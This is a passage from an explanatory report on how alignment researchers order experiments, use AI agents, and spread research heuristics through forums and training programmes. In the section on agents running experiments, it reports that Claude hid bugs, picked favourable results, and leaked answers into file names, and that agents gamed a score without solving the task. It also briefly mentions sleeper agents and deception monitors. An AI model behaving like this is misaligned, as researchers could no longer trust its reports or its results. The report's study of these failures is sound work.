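To see why the last column of the table gives the best order, take two neighbouring tasks with durations *t₁* and *t₂* and success probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*. Doing the first one first takes *t₁* + *p₁t₂* on average, and doing the second one first takes *t₂* + *p₂t₁*. The first total is smaller when

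(1 − *p₁*)/*t₁* > (1 − *p₂*)/*t₂*

With more than two tasks, you can sort them by this number, because swapping any two neighbours that are out of order shortens the expected time. Steinhardt thought you would have to compare every possible order, which quickly becomes impractical.

Steinhardt preferred a version in which failure can show up at any point during a task. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* without one is *p* = e^(−λ*t*), so λ = ln(1/*p*)/*t*, and the task with the highest rate comes first. The two versions can disagree, as in Steinhardt's example of a 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance. If you learn the result only at the end, the short task should come first. If failures can show up along the way, the long task should come first, because its failure rate is slightly higher, at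 0.38% per minute against 0.35%. Steinhardt says both assumptions are somewhat wrong in practice, and that nobody can estimate the probabilities this precisely.

Researchers can often save more time by learning about a task without finishing it, which Steinhardt calls "de-risking". Suppose the two-day check on the monitor needs newly labelled conversations, so the ten-day task must come first. The best order then takes 14 days on average. If the researcher instead spends one day labelling 200 conversations by hand, and these are enough for the check, the average falls to 9.5 days.

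A researcher using this method writes down the remaining tasks, guesses how long each will take and how likely it is to fail, and starts with whichever could end the project soonest. Steinhardt also recommends keeping a log of guessed and actual times. The method guards against spending weeks on work that a later failure will make worthless. It takes some planning time and produces a lot of work that nobody will keep, such as the 200 hand-labelled conversations.

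Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and then completed a project every four months on average. He adds that other changes contributed, so his record alone can't show how much the ordering rule helped.

### Cheap experiments, run often

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, applies the same idea to language models. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he lists what he looks for in collaborators, with rough weights. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, and choosing the general direction of the research counts for 10%. He says the weights fit his own highly experimental work, and that he often sets the direction himself when working with junior collaborators.

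When Perez wants a model to do something, he tries the cheapest method first and moves on only if it fails:

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to chatbots, rewriting the instructions as mistakes appear.
2. Add between one and ten examples of good answers to the instructions.
3. Add many more examples from a labelled dataset.
4. Have the model write several answers, and use another model to pick the best.
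5. Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples.
6. Use reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good answers. This is the last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code.

In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview with two other researchers, Perez recalled how this saved time on one of his own projects. He was paying people to write questions to test whether models say they want power, and each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get a language model to write the questions instead, and by the end of the weekend he had a working set of tests.

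In Perez's scheme, the researcher ordinarily starts the day with the results of an experiment that ran overnight, decides what to try next, writes the code during the day and starts the new run in the evening. To keep each run to about 16 hours or less, Perez suggests using smaller models or cutting the test set to between 300 and 1,000 questions. A smaller test set makes the scores less precise. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about six percentage points with 300 questions and three with 1,000.

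The routine keeps researchers from waiting a long time for answers, or reading for weeks when a test would settle the matter. It also steers them towards questions they can answer in a day. Perez considers a month of work before a project's first experiment a warning sign. But he admits that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, may have needed many months of skilled work before it produced anything. A beginner who followed the rule strictly would have rejected one of the most influential methods in the field.

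### Exploring, understanding and distilling

Neel Nanda leads a team in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. His *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) divides the work that follows the choice of a problem into exploring, understanding and distilling. He thinks researchers who run plenty of quick experiments and still feel lost have often mistaken which of these stages they are in.

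While exploring, the researcher doesn't yet know which question to ask. She plots data in different ways, tries small experiments, keeps a document of the most interesting results, and regularly asks whether she is learning enough to justify the time. Nanda says junior researchers get stuck at this stage because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step. Exploring can also take up a large part of a project. A fellow who worked under Alex Turner and Alex Cloud at MATS in early 2026 reports in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026) that their team explored for about five of its 12 weeks. As far as the fellow could tell, most other teams explored for two weeks at most.

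The understanding stage begins when the researcher has a hypothesis that evidence could count against. She should then look for other explanations of her results. In *My Research Process*, the second post in the sequence, Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper after noticing a boring explanation that nobody tested.

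Nanda advises researchers to ask how likely a result is under each explanation. The deception monitor described earlier might separate honest answers from deceptive ones 95% of the time, but on a dataset where the deceptive answers are also longer. A score like this might have a 60% chance if the monitor detects deception and a 50% chance if it only measures length. The result would then raise the odds that it detects deception rather than length by a factor of only 1.2. A new test with answers of equal length would provide much stronger evidence, though it would delay work on the next idea and might overturn the result.

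Distilling means reducing the findings to a few claims and then collecting enough evidence to convince a sceptical reader. This guards against results that convince only the person who produced them. Nanda tells the fellows he supervises to start distilling a month before a conference deadline, because people often discover while writing that an experiment is missing. Distilling takes time from new experiments, and Nanda warns that researchers who think about publication too early start choosing questions that will look good.

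### Speed and prior thought

Perez says researchers can choose a project by starting from an important problem and looking for an approach, or by starting from something that seems to work and seeing where it leads. He thinks alignment researchers underrate the second way. He has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment, find a persuasive criticism of every idea and get discouraged, when they could have run a small training experiment in an hour. In the builder/breaker method, by contrast, researchers look for the criticism first.

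A commenter on the interview called this a recipe for mediocre projects. The commenter argued that people who begin with whatever seems quick and whatever others are discussing will produce papers that get attention but that somebody else would probably have written anyway. Perez replied that people who dislike his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He believes some existing agendas are promising but short of people, so fast work could double the good research done on one of them. He agreed that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor. So they mostly disagree about whether alignment lacks good ideas or people to carry them out.

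Steinhardt recommends thinking before experimenting for a different reason, because researchers learn very little from a failed experiment by itself. An approach with three steps and ten ways to do each has 1,000 versions, and a failure may rule out only one. Finding out why that version failed may rule out hundreds. Steinhardt once spent months on several approaches to a problem before noticing that they all failed for the same reason, although he'd had the data to see this within a couple of weeks.

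A commenter on Perez's tips doubted that this works for neural networks, because it is hard to show that a general idea about them can't succeed. They preferred to test many approaches as fast as possible until one works. According to another comment, language model research has so many easy problems left that people who get stuck should usually switch to another. That is sensible advice for a researcher who needs results, but if everyone follows it, nobody will work for long on a hard problem, even the most important one.

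Steinhardt's rule can settle some of these cases, because thinking also takes time and might reveal a fatal flaw. Suppose half a day of thought has a 20% chance of finding one, and a three-day experiment has a 50% chance. Thinking should come first, because its rate is 40% per day, compared with about 17% for the experiment. If the experiment takes only an hour, it should come first even with a 10% chance of finding the flaw.

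Nanda adds that different people need opposite advice, since some cling to a failing idea for months and others never start. He expects readers to know which mistake they tend to make. Experienced researchers may well know, but someone on a first project has little experience to judge from.

Chan also described a mistake that some researchers make when they move too fast. They come to trust only results, stop asking why anything happens, and end up trying one small variation after another. In 2022 he thought this was more typical of universities and companies than of the alignment forums. When he reviewed his post in December 2024, he still thought the advice was good but no longer actively recommended the post, partly because alignment researchers had moved so far towards experiments and partly because others had published the same advice.

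### Questions that present models cannot answer

Perez accepts that quick experiments are less useful when the uncertainty isn't about facts they could reveal. He gives the example of "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous flaw so that they can study it. The researchers first have to decide which flaw is worth demonstrating. Perez's colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about this, which helped lead the team to "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove.

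In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends studying questions about future systems through proxy tasks that researchers can test on today's models, as part of a wider change in his team's direction. One common proxy uses a weak model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. Researchers can run this experiment now and measure the result, but they can't measure how closely the weak model's mistakes resemble those people would make. Abram Demski's doubt about extending results from current systems to much more capable ones also applies here.

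*Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that alignment research is easier to evaluate when experiments or formal methods can check it, and that AI systems should do a lot of this kind of research first to help with the rest. A commenter objected that the two kinds don't separate so neatly. Even an ordinary experiment depends on conceptual work, because researchers may not be measuring what they think they are. For example, a deception monitor may really be measuring length.

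Some questions become testable if researchers wait. Chan observed in his 2024 review that many projects that were conceptual in 2022 had become experimental because the models had improved so much. This is a reason to keep a list of untestable questions and revisit it whenever a new model comes out, though doing so doesn't help with questions that can only be answered by experiments on a dangerous system.

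### When AI agents run the experiments

*Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, January 2025) repeated the 70% weight on getting ideas to work quickly and recommended software for doing it. By 2026, AI agents could write the code and run the whole experiment. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted by Willison (2026), said he used to check whether a question was worth pursuing by putting together something crude or asking a student, but now he needs only an agent and a few days of computing.

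In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, BlueDot, which trains newcomers to AI safety, tells learners on a 30-hour project to let agents write all their code. It accepts that people should write code themselves in some other situations.

Agents also change the best order of tasks. If an agent cuts the time needed to build the monitor's software from five days to half a day, including review, that task's score in the table rises from 4% to 40%. The task should then come first, ahead of the check that was the obvious starting point.

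More computing power can also shorten the wait for results. The MATS fellow at first ran experiments overnight, much as Perez advises, then realised that 32 processors can do in half an hour what two do in eight hours. MATS paid for the computing, budgeting $1,000 per fellow per week, and a few fellows who used reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. A researcher without funding can't speed up experiments this way.

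The researcher's attention is now the scarce resource. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, a 2026 guide, describes a good day as one on which the researcher thinks of an experiment, gives it to an agent, does something else, and comes back to a report. Its author finds that reviewing these reports takes the most time. The guide recommends having the agent put the result first and the interpretation last. When an experiment is hard to follow, it recommends asking for a single short program that reproduces the main finding. It advises a brief check for major errors in exploratory work, and full verification only when later work depends on a result.

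That saves a lot of effort, but it is less likely to catch false negatives than false positives. People will build on a false result that makes an idea look good and eventually check it, whereas a researcher who drops a good idea because a bug made it look bad has no reason to look again.

The MATS fellow's experience suggests that such bugs are common. The fellow could manage two agents working on separate experiments, but with four, every experiment had critical logical flaws because one person couldn't keep track of them. The fellow also found that Claude hid bugs, picked out favourable results and dismissed bad ones as noise. When asked to set up a blind comparison in which a second agent had to guess what behaviour a dataset showed, Claude often put the behaviour's name in the file name. This is one person's account, mostly of models from early 2026, but it makes Nanda's advice about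 scepticism more urgent, because researchers now have to doubt work they didn't do.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) predicted in March that agents would take over nearly all clearly specified technical work within a year. The difficult parts would then be turning a vague worry into a precise question and judging which directions matter, and he did not expect AI to replace human judgment there within 18 months. If he is right, Perez's answer to his critic is much weaker, because agents can supply the labour that existing agendas lacked. Ryan Kidd of MATS sees a similar change in hiring. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he says the strong demand for people who develop an agenda through repeated experiments is starting to shift as agents make the engineering easier.

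Agents have already done more than carry out instructions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had devised methods for reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, and that their best method for deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. Those tasks gave the agents a score to try to raise. In an earlier Anthropic study, agents working on the weak-supervisor problem found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. They stopped only when they were limited to about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

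*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally. When researchers turn an alignment question into a score, the agents often miss the point of the question. Independent runs also tend to settle on the same strategies and fail in the same ways, so getting the same answer from a repeated run is weaker evidence than it might seem.

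## How do heuristics get names and spread through forums?

Most of the heuristics described so far reached newcomers through forum posts. Usually somebody notices a habit that seems to help, describes it in a post and gives it a short name. Other people link to the post to recommend the habit or argue about it. Votes and topic pages help new readers find the post, and once a year LessWrong's users pick older posts they think are still worth reading. A post becomes a reference post when enough people link to it as the standard account of an idea or method.

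### What a label does

Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers on LessWrong, calls a short label for an idea a "concept handle" because it gives people something to pick the idea up by. Jacob Steinhardt's rule for ordering experimental tasks can be used in calculations and is more exact than Lawrence Chan's advice to touch reality as soon as possible. But a supervisor can ask "Have you touched reality yet?" during a meeting, and the student will probably remember the question a month later.

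Names also help critics. Alex Turner thought the propose-and-attack habit was leading researchers to focus on unlikely dangers. When he said so in a comment, he could call the habit "builder/breaker" and readers knew what he meant. Without the name, he would have had to describe the habit first, and anyone could have replied that they did something slightly different.

Duncan Sabien, another LessWrong writer, described the main drawback. He coined the word "sazen" for a phrase that accurately sums up an idea for people who already understand it, but doesn't give anyone else enough to reconstruct it. A newcomer may hear the phrase, find that it makes sense, and wrongly conclude that they understand the idea. "Touch reality" fits this description. Chan meant a test whose result could show that a belief was wrong, but someone who has heard only the phrase could spend three weeks writing software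 and reasonably believe they were following his advice.

Experienced people can also use one label for different things. Abram Demski's version of builder/breaker is less strict than the one in the 2021 report on latent knowledge, and two researchers could recommend "builder/breaker" to each other for years without noticing that they mean different versions. The quickest way to find out is to have both judge the same case, such as Demski's example of a plan that fails only if billions of coins all land tails.

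### Links, votes and topic pages

Authors can save space by linking a label to the original post instead of explaining it. Readers who follow the link get the full account, including any warnings, but others see only the label, which is how a sazen reaches people who have never read the original post.

On LessWrong, votes determine how prominently a post appears. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how the site's users discuss AI risk, explains that a user's vote counts for more as they gain karma, the points they earn from other people's votes. Moderators also read every new user's first contribution. If a newcomer's vote were worth one point and an established user's were worth five, ten established users who liked a post would outweigh 40 newcomers who disliked it. The extra weight goes to people whose earlier writing was popular, which doesn't necessarily mean that their research turned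 out to be right.

New posts soon push older ones down the front page, so topic pages matter for anything meant to last. The research taste page by Raemon and colleagues lists 30 posts on LessWrong and eight on the Alignment Forum. Five of the 30 have 45% of the points. Paul Christiano's "My research methodology", from March 2021, is the earliest account of the habit behind builder/breaker. It has the second-highest score, 162 points, but the page ranks it nineteenth by relevance. A post about nuclear espionage, with 34 points, is eighth. A newcomer who reads only the first ten posts will miss Christiano's.

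### The annual review

Every December, LessWrong's users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them, and then vote on which were the best. The site collects the winners and labels them. The delay gives readers time to find out whether they still use an idea after the excitement has passed.

Of the 30 posts about research taste, only Christiano's and Chan's have a written review. Chan reviewed his own post in December 2024, nearly two years after it appeared on LessWrong, to say that he no longer actively recommended it. Few methods guides include a note from their author about when the advice stopped being needed.

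The review still collects opinions, and voters can reward a post for raising an important question even if its argument is weak. One user gave four points to a post by John Wentworth about how ideas spread because the question seemed important, and said they would have given it nine if he had argued it better. Users who tried a method and gave up also have little reason to write a review, a weakness that reviews share with expert endorsements.

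### Builder/breaker from 2021 to 2022

The history of builder/breaker is short enough to follow step by step.

| Date | Step | Connection to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Christiano describes alternating between an algorithm and a story in which it fails | Earliest of these accounts |
| December 2021 | Christiano, Cotra and Xu turn the habit into a dialogue between a builder and a breaker | Shared author |
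| August 2022 | Mark Xu publishes a guide to theoretical research | Xu co-wrote the dialogue |
| September 2022 | Demski publishes "Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion" | Uses the label and credits the dialogue |
| 2022 | Wentworth has trainees at MATS build a game tree of alignment | Similar procedure |

Christiano already had the habit of proposing a solution and then looking for ways it could fail nine months before the dialogue named these two roles "builder" and "breaker". Early in 2022 his organisation, ARC, offered cash prizes for new proposals on the latent knowledge problem, so entrants had a practical reason to learn how a breaker would attack their ideas.

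Xu's guide draws on the same work, but it is weak evidence of spread because Xu helped write the dialogue. Demski's post is better evidence. He worked at a different organisation, MIRI, and he put the label in his title and said where he had found it. He added that the method was more or less the ordinary one in philosophy, but that seeing it written out had made some things clearer to him. He borrowed a name and an explicit description of something he could already do.

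The origin of Wentworth's exercise is harder to trace. It closely resembles builder/breaker, and the dates are compatible with borrowing, but people have often arrived at this procedure by other routes. In the 1960s the philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote a dialogue in which students propose proofs about polyhedra and find counterexamples, and computer security teams have long assigned people to attack their own systems. To show that Wentworth took the exercise from ARC, you would need a link, a statement from him, or an unusual detail that the two share and the older versions lack.

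Turner's complaint about how people usually practised builder/breaker suggests that people other than these authors were using it by late 2022, but doesn't show how many.

### Studies of the community and its forums

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the wider setting in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). An epistemic culture is a community's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to accept. In the abstract, they argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one. These communities share an interest in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement to find ways of doing the most good) and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

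Ahmed and colleagues support the argument by describing four sites:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the work began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund's grants and the careers website 80,000 Hours. The fund was a charity financed by the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models and reads forum posts about making them safer in her spare time.

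Builder/breaker passed through at least three of the four sites, since it came from a research report, spread through forum posts and had a prize attached. Demski's post came only nine months after the dialogue, which fits Ahmed's comment to the podcast's hosts that people post research without peer review and build on one another's work very quickly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes safety researchers building their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities.

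Formal publication may not add much checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28%. Navaie also studied claims about AI systems, and claims about research methods may be checked more or less often.

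Ahmed and colleagues show how the parts of the community connect, but describing four chosen sites can't show how much each one matters. They don't compare AI safety with another field, though university departments also recruit students, circulate drafts and award prizes. They also don't follow a particular heuristic from person to person. Ahmed has mentioned interviewing people in the field, but those interviews may belong to a second project on how alignment researchers work.

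The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about AI and power. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, said in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said the editors wanted a supportive process because earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of the community. Those earlier reviewers may have been unfair, but reviewers who share an author's outlook are less likely to ask for a comparison that might weaken the argument.

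In 2022, Jan Kirchner and colleagues gathered a large collection of alignment papers and forum posts and grouped them by subject. They found that the field was growing fast, with several subfields developing side by side. Their results are now a record of the field before ChatGPT.

*From Paperclips to Bombs* covers the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It identifies two ways of discussing risk, based on an initial reading of a sample of posts. "Abstract" posts argue about future catastrophes, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals. "Tangible" posts discuss the misuse of existing systems, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. The researchers wrote 32 example sentences of each kind, and a program then sorted 884 posts by how closely their wording matched the examples.

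The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% after it. To check the program, the researchers classified 40 posts by hand, and it agreed with their joint verdict on 85% of them. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 71% to 93%. The increase also appeared when they left out posts the program was unsure about, so it is probably real. They can't show that ChatGPT caused all of it, because they had no comparable forum that the release didn't affect.

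They conclude, on weaker evidence, that the same people changed what they wrote about and that the forum didn't split into camps. They report that 94% of authors wrote both kinds of post if uncertain classifications count, and 2.3% if only the clearest do. But 454 people wrote the 901 posts first collected, an average of two each. For 94% to have written both kinds, nearly everyone would have had to write exactly two posts, one of each kind, which is hard to believe. The 2.3% figure is hard to interpret because few authors would have two posts left after the filtering.

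The study shows that a public event can change what forum users discuss within months. A heuristic may likewise become popular when the available problems start to suit it. Chan's advice to run experiments early became easier to follow as language models improved, so it might have spread even without his post. To separate the effect of the post from that of better models, somebody could count how often people used his phrase and linked to the post before and after each new model.

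### Do typical researchers decide what spreads?

Wentworth has argued that the median researcher in a field, the one in the middle by ability, largely determines which ideas spread. He asks readers to imagine a field in which most people understand statistics badly. The best researchers notice that a popular result depends on faulty analysis, but far more of their colleagues miss the error and repeat the result. Wentworth concludes that a small community of unusually capable people can outperform a whole field, because bad ideas spread less easily there.

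As evidence, he cites the replication crisis, the discovery that many published results, notably in psychology, don't hold up when someone repeats the study. He says fields with bad replication records tend to attract students with lower average IQs than fields with good ones. A commenter on the post pointed out that this doesn't distinguish the effect of a field's median members from that of its best. If one field's whole distribution lies 15 points below another's, its top 1% are also 15 points lower, so the pattern would look the same if only the top 1% mattered.

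Other commenters doubted the mechanism. In an election each person has one vote, but a few researchers publish in the leading journals, run the laboratories and train most of the students. Any one of them can stop or require a bad practice in a whole laboratory. Another commenter recalled a researcher who knew the work in their field was shaky but carried on because that was how people built careers. If many researchers are in that position, better statistical training won't help much.

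An objection also came from engineering, where a typical engineer can see whose machine works and copy that person without being able to judge the design. Typical researchers may likewise spread good ideas well wherever results are easy to see. Alignment theory lacks such results because nobody can yet test whether its ideas work in practice, but experimental work is somewhat better off.

Several commenters disliked the flattering conclusion. If the median member also decides what spreads in a small community, that community escapes the problem only when its median member is better than the field's, which Wentworth's readers had an obvious motive to believe about themselves.

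The argument also conflates two kinds of influence. A few people may supply most of the ideas that everyone hears, while ordinary researchers decide which to adopt. Suppose that 20 prominent researchers each reach 100 newcomers and 80 ordinary researchers each reach five. The prominent researchers account for 2,000 of the 2,400 contacts, or 83%. If they offer ten ideas and the newcomers keep only the two easiest to apply, both they and the newcomers have shaped the outcome.

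LessWrong's voting records could help test the claim. Researchers could compare early votes from high-karma users with early votes from everyone else, and see which better predicts how often people link to a post two years later. They would still need a separate measure of research ability, because karma measures popularity.

### Prestige in computer science

Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, studied who spreads ideas in an established field, using records of 5,032 professors at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They ranked each department's prestige by how well it placed its graduates as professors elsewhere. Eighteen of the departments had trained half of the professors.

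They first checked whether new professors bring ideas to the departments that hire them. They had the titles and dates of 200,476 publications by 2,583 of the professors, and they searched these titles for five topics. They counted a department as having adopted a topic by hiring if the first person there to work on it was a new professor who had worked on it before arriving. To estimate how many of these cases would happen by chance, they shuffled the titles among all the publications and counted again.

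| Topic | Adopted by hiring | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modelling | 35% | 23% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |

Hiring made a clear difference for every topic except deep learning. In 81% of the cases where a department adopted an idea through hiring, the idea came from a more prestigious department. Deep learning may have been so popular that existing professors took it up without waiting for a new colleague.

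Morgan and colleagues then simulated how an idea spreads through the whole network. One department starts with the idea. Each department that adopts it has one chance to pass it along each link to a department that hired one of its graduates, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A higher *p* represents a better idea. The simulation stops when no more departments adopt it.

Good ideas usually spread widely wherever they started, but weak ones went much further if they came from a prestigious department. The researchers summarised the trade-off with a formula for an idea's effective probability of spreading:

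*p\** = −*p* / log(1 − *d*)

Here *d* is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth, and so on. Two ideas with the same *p\** reach about the same share of departments. With natural logarithms, −log(0.9) is about 0.105 and −log(0.5) is about 0.693, so an idea from the fifth tenth needs a *p* about 6.6 times as high to spread as far as one from the top tenth. If the idea from the top tenth has a 5% chance of passing along each link, the one from the fifth tenth needs a 33% chance. The formula can't be right for the bottom tenth, where *d* is 1 and *p\** is zero however good the idea is.

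A public forum should weaken this advantage, since anyone can read a post without hiring its author. The researchers tested something similar by letting ideas occasionally jump to departments that hiring links couldn't reach. This helped the least prestigious departments a little, but the most prestigious ones kept a large lead. The jumps were random, though, while forum readers choose what to open, often by the author's name or the post's score.

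These results favour the commenters who said that a few well-placed people have most of the influence, at least over where ideas come from. They don't refute Wentworth's claim, which depends on typical researchers being worse than the best at recognising good ideas. The simulation assumes that every department is equally good at this, and that good ideas are equally likely to start anywhere.

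## What do mentors and training programmes pass on that posts do not?

Readers of a forum post get only what its author thought to write down. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) examined how much a written account can leave out. He studied physicists who were learning to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from.

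Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described a detail that the papers didn't convey. The laser has a big, heavy capacitor, and anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, which gave it too much inductance (a tendency to resist rapid changes in current), and the laser didn't work. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because they had seen one there.

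Personal contact could also pass on mistakes. One laboratory gave out the equations for the shape of its laser electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Polanyi's apprentice likewise copies the master's superstitions along with the skill.

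The laser physicists were competing, and some of them held back details on purpose, whereas people who write research guides on LessWrong usually want their readers to succeed. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show you have done something, but never enough for anybody else to do it. Collins also said that his field probably suited his argument unusually well, because the laser was too new for physicists to have picked up the necessary skills during their training. Many attempts to build the laser failed even after a visit.

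The biggest difference is that everybody could tell whether a laser worked. According to Physics Today, a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. When Collins turned to gravitational-wave detectors, physicists were still arguing about whether they worked. Like the laser builders, a newcomer who trains a small model to hide some behaviour can check whether she has succeeded, but one who is learning to play the breaker has little more than the mentor's opinion to go on. Collins's study gives us a reason to expect that written guides leave things out, but it can't show that what alignment mentors add is correct.

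### CFAR's workshops and handbook

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, was teaching habits of thought in person long before MATS existed. Its co-founder Anna Salamon wrote in a December 2025 fundraising post for CFAR that about 1,900 people had attended one of its longer programmes. A standard workshop lasts four and a half days and has about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers.

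CFAR named its techniques, and several of the names spread through the community. In "double crux", two people who disagree look for another claim they disagree about, one that both their positions depend on. Whoever turned out to be wrong about it would then change their mind about the original question. The "Hamming questions", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, are "What is the most important problem in your field?" and "Why aren't you working on it?"

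The written version is the *CFAR Handbook* by Duncan Sabien, who also coined "sazen". It began as worksheets that saved participants from taking notes. Sabien wrote it in 2016, CFAR released it as a PDF in 2020, and LessWrong republished it in 2022 as a series of posts so that people could link to each technique separately.

In a letter to readers, CFAR says the handbook is meant to refresh the memories of people who have attended a workshop. Its staff don't know what happens when anyone else reads it, because they rarely hear from such readers. They guess that usually not much happens, just as reading about swinging a racket probably does little for your tennis. That guess comes from an organisation that earned money from workshops. A commenter on *CFAR Participant Handbook now available to all* estimated that the handbook covered only about two thirds of the progress people had made in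 private.

CFAR's methods reached alignment researchers partly through summer programmes that it ran with MIRI. MIRI's *2016 Summer Program Recap* (2016) describes a 16-day programme for 14 participants that began with a four-day CFAR retreat. Participants then spent two days on MIRI's research agenda and three days working on research topics together. MIRI had hired one full-time and two part-time researchers from the previous year's group.

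By 2019 the summer fellows programme's organisers were openly trying to teach research taste. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* lists "generative research skill" among its aims, which includes finding good questions and noticing promising leads. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* highlighted posts by John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger from the programme's writing day. Both later became mentors at MATS, where they could have passed on habits from CFAR, though they may have had those habits before the programme.

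Salamon is now critical of CFAR's old workshops. She says she and other staff paid most attention to guests who might donate, help spread CFAR's culture, or do good AI safety work, which to them meant having technical ability and thinking in "MIRI-ish ways". She also thinks they presented themselves as having more authority than they deserved. Guests could therefore learn the techniques and also which kinds of thinking the staff admired, and would have had trouble separating the two. As far as she can tell, CFAR's November 2025 workshop didn't have this problem.

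### Wentworth's stream in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Wentworth used his MATS stream to test his ideas about how to produce strong researchers. He put participants into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", a word made from "distiller" and "facilitator".

He reasoned that only a tiny share of possible theories are true, so researchers need a great deal of information to find a true one. Experiments supply that information, and theory helps researchers choose the experiments that would rule out the most possibilities. Few people are good at both, so he paired specialists in each.

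The distillitator helps the theorist turn a vague intuition into an exact claim by asking for examples and repeating the idea back until both people picture the same thing. Distillitators must not suggest solutions or point out ways the idea could fail, because they could easily replace the theorist's half-formed idea with their own by accident. A breaker does almost the opposite. A researcher who uses both methods has to know when an idea is ready for attack, which neither job description covers.

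Wentworth thought at most three people could actively work on the same thing at once. Each person was responsible for one part of the work, but everyone did some of everything so that they would understand one another.

Training took up three weeks of the three-month programme. It included the game tree exercise and the practice in giving concrete examples, along with several others:

- **Conjecture workshops.** One person tries to turn an intuitive argument into a mathematical conjecture while a partner draws the idea out.
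- **Existing evidence.** A pair or small group picks a claim and asks what they would already expect to see in the world if it were true.
- **Runtime estimates.** Trainees read through a program and estimate how long each part will take to run.
- **Fast experiment design.** A group takes an argument and looks for quick ways to probe it.

Trainees can practise runtime estimates without a mentor. Suppose a program multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices with the standard algorithm. That takes about a billion multiplications, so at a billion steps per second it should finish in roughly a second. The trainee then runs the program and sees how far off her estimate was.

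The fast experiment design exercise depended heavily on Wentworth himself. He wanted experiments that give a broad view of a system instead of answering a single yes-or-no question. For example, a researcher can look at the largest singular values of a matrix taken from a neural network, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. This might answer the original question and also reveal something nobody had thought to ask. The groups needed Wentworth to tell them whether their ideas met this standard. The written exercise did not yet teach that judgement, and he said it probably needed more work to make it clear to others.

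Wentworth was unusually careful to say where his ideas came from:

| Part of the stream | Source he gives |
|---|---|
| Moving back and forth between theory and experiment | Jason Crawford's essay on the invention of the transistor |
| A helper who draws out someone else's idea | Nate Soares of MIRI |
| Starting by writing down everything you can think of about a topic | A similar exercise recommended by Soares |
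| The name "distillitator" | Eli Tyre, who had in mind people who explain research and also help others find double cruxes |
| Putting a concrete example before every abstract idea | Eliezer Yudkowsky, he was fairly sure |

Tyre's idea gives a clearer link from CFAR to MATS than Wentworth's attendance in 2019, because it uses a CFAR technique by name. The other links are harder to check because Wentworth hadn't asked Soares whether he endorsed this description of his view, and couldn't find the Yudkowsky post he remembered. A commenter suggested a post it might have been, which draws on a book by the linguist S. I. Hayakawa, so the advice may predate the alignment community.

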